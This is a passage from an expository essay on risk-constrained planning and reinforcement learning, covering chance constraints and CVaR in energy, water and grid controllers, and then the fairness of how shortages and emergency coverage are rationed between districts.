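*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how to fit the chance constraint into the old framework by replacing $Z$ with a quantity that is 1 if the episode's shortfall exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The average of this quantity is the probability of failure. As with any chance constraint, how far a shortfall exceeds the limit doesn't matter, so policy B also passes at 99% reliability.

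A CVaR limit of 5 on the worst 5% of episodes rejects B, whose worst 5% average 100 units, and accepts A. To apply it, the software needs an estimate of how the remaining shortfall is distributed as well as its mean. The worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimated a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ and assumed a bell curve. *GIN* (2022) gives the resulting formula, which for the worst 5% comes to

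$$\text{CVaR} \approx m + 2.06\,s.$$

For policy B, $m$ is 5 and $s$ is about 50, so the estimate is 108, close to the true value of 100. For the worst 1%, the multiplier is 2.67 and the estimate is 138, but the true value is 500. Later versions instead learn a set of quantiles, which can fit a distribution of any shape, but the software can estimate the quantiles for bad outcomes only after such outcomes have occurred in training.

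### Adding the remaining allowance to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, wanted the limit to hold in practically every episode. Leaving out discounting, their method works like this. The controller starts each episode with an allowance $z_0 = d$ and subtracts every shortfall from it:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \text{shortfall}_t.$$

The controller observes the allowance $z_t$ along with its other inputs, such as the reservoir level and the season. Once $z_t$ is negative, a large penalty replaces the usual reward.

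When a reservoir is half full in week 40, the best decision depends on how much of the year's shortfall allowance has been used. If none has been used, the operator can let users go slightly short now to save water for later. Once the allowance is used up, any further shortfall breaks the limit. A policy based only on the water level must make the same decision in both cases. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trace the idea of tracking a running total to 2011 work on chance constraints, and their method lets the operator change the limit after training.

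"Practically every episode" covers only episodes the simulator can generate. If a drought alone causes a shortfall larger than the allowance, no policy can comply. If the penalty is finite, the software may also exceed the allowance when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

### A car that must be charged by morning

*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these constraints on one small supply problem. The controller runs the heat pump, home battery, appliances and car charger of a simulated house in Wellington, New Zealand, with the goal of keeping electricity and battery wear costs low. The car has a 70 kWh battery that should be at least 80% full when the driver leaves, but departure times and trip lengths vary. The controller was trained on weather and prices from 2023 and tested on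 those from 2024.

Over a week, the shortfalls below 80% at the seven departures may total at most 35 percentage points, an average of five a day. The chance constraint allows up to 10% of weeks to exceed this limit. A distributionally robust version applies the same requirement to every pattern of driving within a small Wasserstein distance of the expected one.

Because training works with averages, Yuan and colleagues convert the robust constraint into a stricter average limit. In percentage points, it is roughly

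$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le 35 - 10 - 3.16\,s,$$

where the 10 is a margin for changed driving habits and $s$ is the standard deviation of the weekly shortfall. If $s$ is 5, the average week can fall short by only about 9 points.

They prove that such a limit is sufficient, but the proof replaces $s$ with half the range of possible weekly shortfalls. With a 10% failure probability, the term containing it is already 1.58 times the whole range, so the limit would have to be higher than the worst possible week. The trained controller uses the observed standard deviation instead, so the formula is a sensible rule of thumb but no longer a guarantee.

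The controller also has a guard that checks every action. The charger adds about 10 percentage points an hour, so four hours before departure the battery must be at least 40% full. If an action would take it below that line, the guard makes the car charge. To see what the policies had learned on their own, Yuan and colleagues switched off the car's guard for all but the last row of this table:

| Training constraint | Annual cost (NZ$) | Days the car left below 80% | Weeks over the limit |
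|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 2,883 | 288 | 65% |
| Fixed penalty on shortfall | 2,944 | 258 | 6% |
| Chance constraint | 2,997 | 245 | 18% |
| Chance constraint with margin for changed habits | 3,028 | 205 | 9% |
| The same, also trained on harder trips | 3,143 | 214 | 13% |
| The same, with the guard on | 3,273 | 0 | 0% |

Replacing the average limit with the chance constraint cut the share of bad weeks from 65% to 18% and raised the cost by 4%. Some of that improvement may come from another difference between the two versions, since the one with the average limit also predicted only the mean of future shortfalls.

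Every unguarded policy left the car below 80% on more than half of all days. This doesn't necessarily mean the policies failed to learn, because a shortfall limit of five points a day lets the car leave at 75% every morning, which is below the floor the driver cares about.

The full robust version also missed its own target, with 13% of weeks over the limit instead of 10%. Training on harder trips made no statistically clear difference. The fixed penalty was cheaper than the chance constraint and had the fewest bad weeks, so I don't think the table is proof that constraints beat a well-chosen penalty. The difficulty is in choosing the penalty. In a separate comparison using a different learning method with fixed penalties, one of five training runs left the car short of charge every day, and the other four broke the limits on indoor temperature.

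The guard eliminated missed departures and added NZ$130 a year to the cost. With the guard on, removing the robust constraint caused no missed departures, and the difference in cost was within the noise between training runs. So the guard is mainly what keeps the car charged, while the learned policy's role is to reduce costs within the guard's limits. Under imperfect forecasts, the complete system cost 8.6% less than a set of hand-written rules that also never missed a departure.

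The guard's formula assumes the departure time is known, so a driver who leaves two hours earlier than expected could find the battery at 60%.

### Backup power in familiar and unfamiliar years

Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, compare a wider range of limits on a larger problem. They calculate the best policy exactly instead of learning it by trial, so training errors don't affect the comparison. In their problem, thirteen gas plants back up offshore wind. The plants' combined output can change by only 1.5 gigawatts an hour, so the operator has to raise it before the wind drops. They fitted the model to data from 2006 to 2020, then simulated every year from 2006 to 2023 except 2014.

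| What the operator asks for | Unmet demand per year, 2006–2020 (GWh) | Unmet demand per year, 2021–2023 (GWh) | Total cost over all years, compared with first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 304 | 1,080 | |
| No cuts three hours in a row | 283 | 840 | +0.7% |
| No cuts two hours in a row | 251 | 271 | +1.4% |
| Cap on average unmet demand | 237 | 350 | +0.1% |
| Cuts in at most 0.5% of hours | 237 | 558 | −0.1% |
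| Lowest CVaR of cost, worst 10% of hours | 188 | 98 | +10.9% |
| Lowest CVaR of cost, worst 1% of hours | 79 | 10 | +34.9% |

The costs include a charge for unmet demand, set at 30 times the price of fuel. Khojaste and colleagues limit cuts in consecutive hours by adding a counter to the state, much as Sootla and colleagues add the remaining allowance. The CVaR rows have no such counter and rank single hours by cost, so six hours of cuts in one night count the same as six scattered over the year. When all cuts were banned, the model had no solution until it included a fourteenth plant.

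The cap on average unmet demand was 43.8 GWh a year, but the plan left 237 GWh unmet even in the years used to fit the model. This is probably because the model sorts demand into four levels, which smooths out the peaks. Solving the simplified model exactly therefore doesn't guarantee that the plan will stay under the cap on the full grid.

In the later years, the plan with the lowest average cost left more than three times as much demand unmet as before, while the CVaR plans left less. The more cautious plans looked expensive in the fitted years, but in 2021–2023 the plan for the worst 10% of hours cost only 0.2% more than the first plan and left 91% less demand unmet. The plan that capped average unmet demand cost 9.5% less than the plan with no cap, because it avoided many charges for lost power.

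Learned controllers have done fairly well in similar tests. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two controllers for a system of 54 generators, one trained to minimize cost and the other trained with adjustable penalties for overloaded lines and shortfalls in reserve capacity. The first had too little reserve in 7% of cases, while the second always had enough, even when demand was 15% higher than in training, but cost 2.2 times as much to run. The second controller's overload rate rose from 6% to 9% under the higher demand and to 16% when the lines could carry 15% less.

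Yuan and colleagues made the car leave 2.6 hours earlier, return five hours later and drive three times as far. The guarded controllers that had met both limits under normal conditions missed at most one departure in the year, while missed departures rose from 5 to 14 under a conventional planner that used expected driving times. The guard still worked because it recalculates from the actual battery level, and the charger still ran at the speed used in that calculation. The tests did not include misleading measurements, which were the fault in Malawi.

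### Why rare shortages are hard to learn

If a policy fails in one episode out of 100, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no failure. The policy then appears never to fail, so training lowers the penalty weight on shortfall and moves the policy towards even less protection. WCSAC has a related weakness, because it sets the penalty weight from its own estimate of the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that if this estimate is too low early in training, the penalty stays too small. The paper instead sets the weight from the worst episodes that have occurred, which helps only after some failures have been observed.

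Caution can also stop the software from finding the safe option. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a simple maze, where the penalty must average no more than 5 across the worst 5% of episodes. The long route always has a penalty of 4. The short route usually has a penalty of 2, but this rises to 20 if a hidden guard is there. WCSAC learned to take the long route in six of ten training runs when the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, and in three of ten when it appeared in 10%. In the failed runs it could get stuck and take neither route, apparently because it overestimated the penalty for the long one. A version that deliberately tries uncertain options succeeded in all ten runs at 15% and in eight at 10%. On a real water network, trying uncertain options would mean causing shortages to learn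 about them.

Simulators can generate many training episodes. Pan and colleagues trained their grid controllers on 20 million half-hour steps, equivalent to more than 1,100 years of operation, in under nine minutes. But simulated years often reuse a short data record. Yuan and colleagues trained their controller for 2,000 simulated weeks, or 38 years, using only weather from 2023. More episodes of that kind expose the controller to unusual trips but not to an unusually cold winter.

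*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory to estimate the far tail from moderately bad outcomes, which are more common. Like Deo and Murthy's extrapolation for chance constraints, this works if the worst cases continue the pattern of the milder ones.

Even in small problems, a controller's performance depends on learning errors as well as on whether it targets the average outcome or the worst ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a shop that holds at most 15 units and orders at most five at a time. After 50,000 training episodes, the ordinary learned policy achieved 86% of the best possible average return. Using the same trained network to improve the worst 5% of outcomes raised the average return in that tail by about 4%, and raised the overall average to 90% of the best possible.

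### Which users the controller cuts

Most of these objectives don't account for who loses supply. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of power-grid tasks, sets the limit on load shedding to zero and counts a violation whenever total generation is below total demand, so a blackout in one district counts the same as a slight cut everywhere. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a CVaR to the total power cut across all the local grids. In the reservoir task of *Gym4ReaL* (2025), the software weighs a single daily deficit against flooding and wasted water.

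Even for a single user, a tail limit can protect something other than supply. McCarthy and colleagues trained controllers for a building with random power cuts and limited how far the indoor temperature could stray over a month. The controller with an average limit exceeded it, reaching 773 against a limit of 720. WCSAC, which uses a tail limit, brought the average over the worst 5% of months down to 700, but its penalty for drawing power from the grid more than doubled. During the power cuts, it also left 8% more energy demand unmet than the controller with the average limit, because the limit applied to temperature rather than supply.

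Each district $k$ could have its own limit, $\mathbb{E}[Z_k] \le d_k$, and its own multiplier $\lambda_k$. The framework already allows this, and Yuan and colleagues use separate limits for the car and the indoor temperature. *Risk-Sensitive Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2025), which doesn't involve learning, assigns a separate value to lost power at each point in the network. This makes the rationing rule visible, but it favours cutting power first where that value is low. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) rewards a controller for keeping two reservoirs equally full relative to their targets. This evens out the stored water, but not necessarily the water people receive.

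Training a controller without separate limits still produces a rationing rule, because the controller has to cut someone's supply in a shortage. The rule is whatever scored best in training, and nobody has written it down. The operator can find out who bears the cuts only by simulating many shortages and counting the losses in each district.

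## Who goes short under each formulation

Learned controllers, like most of the cases so far, ration by a rule that nobody wrote down. In those cases, the planner chose a risk measure and a quantity to apply it to, and who went short then depended on costs or geography.

| Case | What the guarantee covers | How planners measure the remaining risk | Who goes short | Who pays for protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
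| Berlin heating | Total heat in the network | Probability of a shortage in each period, or CVaR of the cost of unmet heat | Whoever the operator cuts that day | The operator, through running costs |
| West African harvests | Calories in a region or pool | Probability of a shortage | Regions without spare land | Growers, and productive regions most of all in the farmers' fund |
| Cape Town's water | Each class of user | A separate probability for each class | Farms first and hardest, then the city | Water customers, with a discount for farms |
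| Australian electricity | Total demand in a market region | Average shortfall | Customers in rotation, apart from exempt ones | All customers, through prices |
| Hurricane relief | Total cost, each place, or all places at once | Average cost, CVaR or a probability | Places that are expensive to protect | The relief agency |
| Food bank | Each county's share relative to need | Worst case within a range | Everyone, because food stays in the warehouse | The same people, who get less food |
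| Rail quotas | The volume of each commodity | Worst case within a range | Corn and barley growers | Corn and barley growers, and the railway |
| Malawi's insurance | A payout based on modelled losses | How often the model triggers a payout | Households that relief doesn't reach | The government, later donors |
| Learned controllers | Usually a total per episode | Average, probability or CVaR | Whoever was cheapest to cut in training | The system's owner or users |

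Australia, Cape Town and the food bank had decided in advance how to share a shortage. The burden often falls on people who don't benefit, such as those in the productive regions in the study by Leip and colleagues or the corn growers who lose train space to oats.

### Two districts with different costs

Two districts, A and B, face ten equally likely years. In one of them A lacks 40 tonnes of grain, and in another B does. Each can use only a reserve stored locally, which costs 1 per tonne in A and 3 in B. The cheapest plans are these:

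| What the planner requires | Reserve in A (t) | Reserve in B (t) | Cost | Shortfall in A's bad year (t) | Shortfall in B's bad year (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each district has enough with 90% probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Both have enough at once with 90% probability | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| CVaR of total shortfall, worst 20% of years, at most 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Each district's worst-year shortfall at most 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
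| Both have enough in every listed year | 40 | 40 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

Separate 90% constraints require no reserve, because each district already has enough in nine years out of ten, so people in both districts go short in their bad year. The joint constraint allows a shortage in only one year, so the planner covers A's bad year, which is cheaper to cover, and B's people go short. The CVaR limit allows a total shortfall of 40 tonnes across the two bad years. B's people go short again, because the cheapest 40 tonnes to supply are A's. A cap of 4 tonnes a year on the average total shortfall would give the same plan.

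If the planner instead applies the CVaR to each district, with a limit of 10 on that district's own shortfall over its worst 20% of years, each district may lack 20 tonnes in its bad year, which gives the plan in the fourth row. The total shortfall over the ten years is still 40 tonnes, but each district now bears half. The plan costs 80 instead of 40 because half the grain is now in the more expensive district.

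The risk measure determines how much shortfall remains, and the quantity it applies to largely determines who bears it, though the two choices aren't fully separate. A limit of 20 on the total shortfall in the worst year would also protect both districts, because their bad years differ and each of those years has to meet the limit. If both districts had their bad year at the same time, a worst-year limit of 40 on the total would again leave the whole shortage in B.

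The way the districts share the cost of the joint plan can make the result more unequal. If they split it equally, B's residents pay 20 towards a reserve they can't use.

Separate constraints can also leave the whole system less reliable than any of its parts, as with the two villages in the opening section. In tests on linked local power grids, *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimization for Networked Microgrids* (2021) found that separate constraints never met the required system reliability, while joint constraints came closer to it.

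### An equal chance of help for those who need it

Separate constraints count the years in which a district needs no help toward meeting its guarantee. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2019) avoids this by defining fairness as giving everyone who needs a resource the same probability of getting it, wherever they live.

In one example, a planner must decide before the storms where to place two generators, each of which can power one house, in two coastal villages. In any week, two houses in village A lose power with probability 40%, and three houses in village B with probability 70%. Putting both generators in B helps the most houses, 1.4 a week on average, but a house in A that loses power never gets one. With one generator in each village, the average drops to 1.1 houses, and a house without power has a 50% chance of help in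 A and 33% in B.

A lottery can make the chances equal. If the planner puts both generators in A with probability 40% and both in B with probability 60%, a house without power has a 40% chance of help in either village. The lottery helps an average of 1.16 houses a week, 17% below the maximum.

For some patterns of need, fairness costs nothing. To help the most people, a planner puts each unit where it is most likely to be used, until the probability of needing one more unit is the same everywhere. If need in a place follows an exponential distribution with mean $m$ and the place has $v$ units, that probability is $e^{-v/m}$. The average share of need met is

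$$1 - e^{-v/m},$$

so equalising the probability also equalises the share. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the conflict also disappears for Weibull distributions. With power-law distributions there can be a loss, but it stays below a fixed factor.

The result assumes that a unit costs the same everywhere. If supplies cost three times as much in one district, a planner who wants to help the most people on a fixed budget protects that district less, even with exponential needs. The optimiser did much the same when it chose the reliability levels for relief supplies.

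### Guarantees for only some of the places

Some planners decide openly to guarantee a service to only part of the population. Blanco, Martínez-Antón and Puerto (2026), in *Exponential Conic Optimization for Multi-Regime Service System Design*, model a service such as an ambulance system. Each demand point $a$ has a fixed travel time $t_a$, a target $t_a^*$ for the total response time, and then a random time for waiting and service. With a single service channel that can handle $\mu$ calls a minute and receives $\Lambda$, the chance constraint for that point is

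$$\mathbb{P}(\text{late}) = e^{-(\mu - \Lambda)(t_a^* - t_a)} \le \alpha.$$

The planner has to meet this guarantee for at least a share $\beta$ of the demand points, and the optimisation determines which ones. Without a required share, the cheapest plan would guarantee nothing to anyone.

When every guarantee has the same reliability level and any combination of points is allowed, Blanco and colleagues prove that an optimal plan protects the points with the most slack, $t_a^* - t_a$, because they need the least spare capacity. If the target is the same for everyone, this plan leaves out the places farthest away.

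Suppose five neighbourhoods are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 13 minutes away, and the target is 15 minutes with 95% reliability. Covering the nearest four requires spare capacity of 0.5 calls a minute, because the fourth has 6 minutes of slack after travel. Including the fifth, which has only 2 minutes of slack, would triple the spare capacity required to 1.5. A planner who need only cover 80% of neighbourhoods leaves out the fifth, where calls then meet the target only 63% of the time.

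An ordinary chance constraint allows the floor to be missed in some years, and a different group may go short each time. Here the plan leaves the same places below the floor from one year to the next, including the neighbourhood 13 minutes away.

To limit the harm to those left out, Blanco and colleagues first consider capping the average expected response time of the unprotected points. They reject this because some of those points may meet the target anyway, so the average wouldn't describe the people with bad service. They instead cap the average expected response time among the worst-served share of all demand points, which is a CVaR taken over places. With five neighbourhoods, the worst-served 20% is the farthest one, where the expected time is 15 minutes under the 80% plan. A cap of 14 minutes would require twice the spare capacity and raise that neighbourhood's on-time rate to 86%.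 No cap below 13 minutes is possible, since extra capacity doesn't shorten the drive.

The cap applies to expected times, so it limits how badly a place fares on average but not how long its worst calls take. When the tail contains several places, one place's expected time can still be far above the cap if the others do better.

Blanco and colleagues applied the model to about 265,000 emergency calls from four New York boroughs in 2025, treating each call as a demand point. They varied the required coverage from 70% to 95%. At 80%, about 53,000 calls would have no guarantee. The median total time fell from 70–80 minutes to 15–20 in every borough, and the average for the worst-served share also fell by about an hour. Capacity costs rose by up to 300% in the boroughs, and by 150% to more than 600% depending on the settings.

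Those gains are probably overstated. The recorded times run until the incident closes, so they include treatment and perhaps the trip to hospital. The model represents extra capacity as faster service, which shortens every part of that time, but extra ambulances would mainly shorten the wait.

The targets also affect who gets a guarantee. Blanco and colleagues set each call's target at between 88% and 108% of the time the call actually took. The optimiser therefore protects a call that took two hours, which has a loose target, before one that took 20 minutes, which has a tight target and may lose its guarantee. A high coverage rate by this standard is weak evidence that urgent calls get fast help. Common targets for each type of emergency would make the rate more informative, and a minimum coverage rate for each neighbourhood would stop the optimiser from leaving out remote ones altogether.

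### Equal chances or equal outcomes

If a plan has to leave someone out, it could at least give everyone the same chance of being protected. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) introduces this idea with one donated kidney and two patients who have equal claims to it. Most people would hold a lottery, although one patient will go without the kidney with or without one.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case like this against the economist John Harsanyi, who had argued that a rational planner should maximise the sum of people's expected well-being. That sum is the same with or without the lottery, but Diamond thought the lottery was better because it gives both people a "fair shake".

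Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, puts the weight on how people end up. The difference is easiest to see with four ways of giving aid to two people, Ann and Bob, when a coin toss decides what happens. An unequal division is worth less than its average to a planner who dislikes inequality. As an illustration, suppose the equal amount per person that would be just as good is

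$$e(u_1, u_2) = \left(\frac{\sqrt{u_1} + \sqrt{u_2}}{2}\right)^2.$$

Giving 4 units to one person and none to the other is then as good as giving 1 unit to each. The equal-chances score is $e$ applied to Ann's and Bob's average amounts. Fleurbaey's score is the average of $e$ applied to the result of each toss.

| Plan | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Average per person | Equal-chances score | Fleurbaey's score |
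|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always gets the aid | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The coin decides who gets it | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| They share it equally | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both get aid or neither does | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The scores differ only on the coin toss between Ann and Bob. The toss is as good as sharing under the equal-chances score, but no better than always choosing Ann under Fleurbaey's.

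Fleurbaey's main objection to the equal-chances score is that it can rank a plan above an alternative even when every possible result of the plan scores lower than that alternative. If the prize in the coin toss rises from 4 to 5, Ann and Bob expect 2.5 each, so the toss scores higher than an equal split of 2 each. But whichever way the coin lands, one person has 5 and the other nothing, which the same formula values at 1.25. The planner therefore knows before the toss that the result will score lower than the split.

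Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that if you know which option you would rightly prefer once you had all the facts, whatever those facts are, you should choose it now. In their example, a stranger can give two children a medicine that leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, valued at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. Another medicine would leave one child, chosen by chance, with full sight and the other with a severe impairment valued at 0.65. Each child's expected benefit is higher with the second medicine, at 0.825. But a stranger who gives extra weight to the worse-off child, and who knew which child would lose under the second medicine, would choose the first, whichever child that was.

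This argument does not entirely rule out Diamond's. John Broome and others reply that a full description of the result should include whether the loser had a fair chance. Losing a fair toss may be less bad than never having had a chance, in which case the results with and without the toss differ. Fleurbaey accepts this possibility but sets it aside by assuming that his measure of well-being already includes everything relevant.

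People also disagree about whether a chance has value of its own. On one view that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss, lotteries are fair only because they prevent favouritism. A planner who leaves district B unprotected only because grain costs more there has no favourites, so on this view a lottery would not make the decision fairer. On the other view, a chance is itself a share of something valuable, and B's people have received none. The second view seems closer to what people in B would complain about, but it doesn't show that a lottery is better than sharing the grain.

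The table's last row is harder to accept in practice. Fleurbaey's score favours shared risks because they leave nobody worse off than a neighbour. Suppose two people each have a 50% chance of dying. He would give the highest priority to preventing a hazard that is certain to kill exactly one of them, and the lowest to preventing one that kills both or neither. A joint chance constraint gives the same order, since the probability of at least one death is 100% in the first case, 75% if the risks are independent, and 50% if the two live or die together. But districts that run short together can't send each other grain, so a planner has a practical reason to fear shared shortages. The score leaves out this reason unless the model includes that help.

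*Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2025) starts from the result that no ranking of risky options can meet minimal requirements of fairness, rationality and respect for people's own preferences under risk together. Fleurbaey's approach gives up some of the respect for those preferences. It also makes the value of protecting one district depend on how well off the others are, even those that face no risk, so a planner can't assess districts one at a time.

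### When the same group always loses

Diamond's argument counts directly against a plan that always leaves the same group short, because that group has no chance of avoiding the shortage. In a single shortage, Fleurbaey's score gives a reason to share the loss between groups, but no reason to prefer a coin toss to deciding in advance which group goes short, unless well-being includes the fairness of the chance.

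The same gap appears when a planner looks at one year at a time. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) contrasts two ways of caring about the worst-off, which for the shortfalls $s_k$ of the two districts are

$$\max_k\, \mathbb{E}[s_k] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\max_k s_k\big].$$

The left-hand measure is the average shortfall of the district that fares worst over time. The right-hand measure is the average of each year's largest district shortfall. If the planner protects only A, both measures equal 4 tonnes a year. If the districts share the protection, the left-hand measure falls to 2, but the right-hand measure stays at 4 because some district is still 20 tonnes short in two years out of ten. A planner who uses only the right-hand measure therefore has no reason to choose sharing.

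*Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021) studies people who arrive one after another for a limited supply, where the same choice arises. It mainly uses the measure based on outcomes, because a rule with equal average shares can still be unfair every time. To choose among rules that do equally well by that measure, it uses a second test, which favors higher average shares for the person who does worst on average. This reduces a standing bias against, for example, whoever arrives last. For districts A and B, the second test would reveal the problem.

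The two sides of the dispute disagree less when there are many shortages. If a coin decides which of two districts to cut in each of ten shortages, each is cut five times on average, though there is an 11% chance that one of them is cut at least eight times. If the districts take turns instead, each is cut exactly five times. Australia's rotating power cuts take turns this way within a single shortage, at least among customers who aren't exempt. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) justifies fairness on average by treating its model as a decision that people face repeatedly.

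Rare disasters don't even out like this. A failure expected once in 50 years may happen only once in a person's adult life, so people who lose everything in it can't count on a later one in which they are protected and others go short. Even if everyone faced the same risk beforehand, these people can end up much worse off over their lives than those who were spared.

Districts A and B could also use a lottery to choose which of them keeps a 40-tonne reserve each year. This would cost 80 on average, the same as sharing the reserve, with 20 tonnes in each district. Each district's average shortfall is 2 tonnes a year either way, so the two options rank equally on the equal-chances view. But a district is 40 tonnes short one year in 20 with the lottery, and 20 tonnes short one year in ten with sharing. If hardship grows with the square of the shortfall, the lottery causes twice as much hardship,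 so sharing is better unless supplying only half the missing grain would not help people.

Lotteries make more sense for goods that planners can't divide, such as whole truckloads. Giving everything to the winner of a fair draw is fair beforehand but leaves the loser with nothing, while a fixed near-equal division may always favour the same person. *Best of Both Worlds* (2020) shows how to combine the two approaches by choosing at random among near-equal divisions, so that nobody prefers another person's chances and any envy afterwards would disappear if one item were removed from the envied person's share. With three identical truckloads for two equally needy towns, each town gets one and a coin toss decides who gets the third. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) identifies some situations in which a division that is free of envy beforehand also has the best chance of being free of it afterwards.
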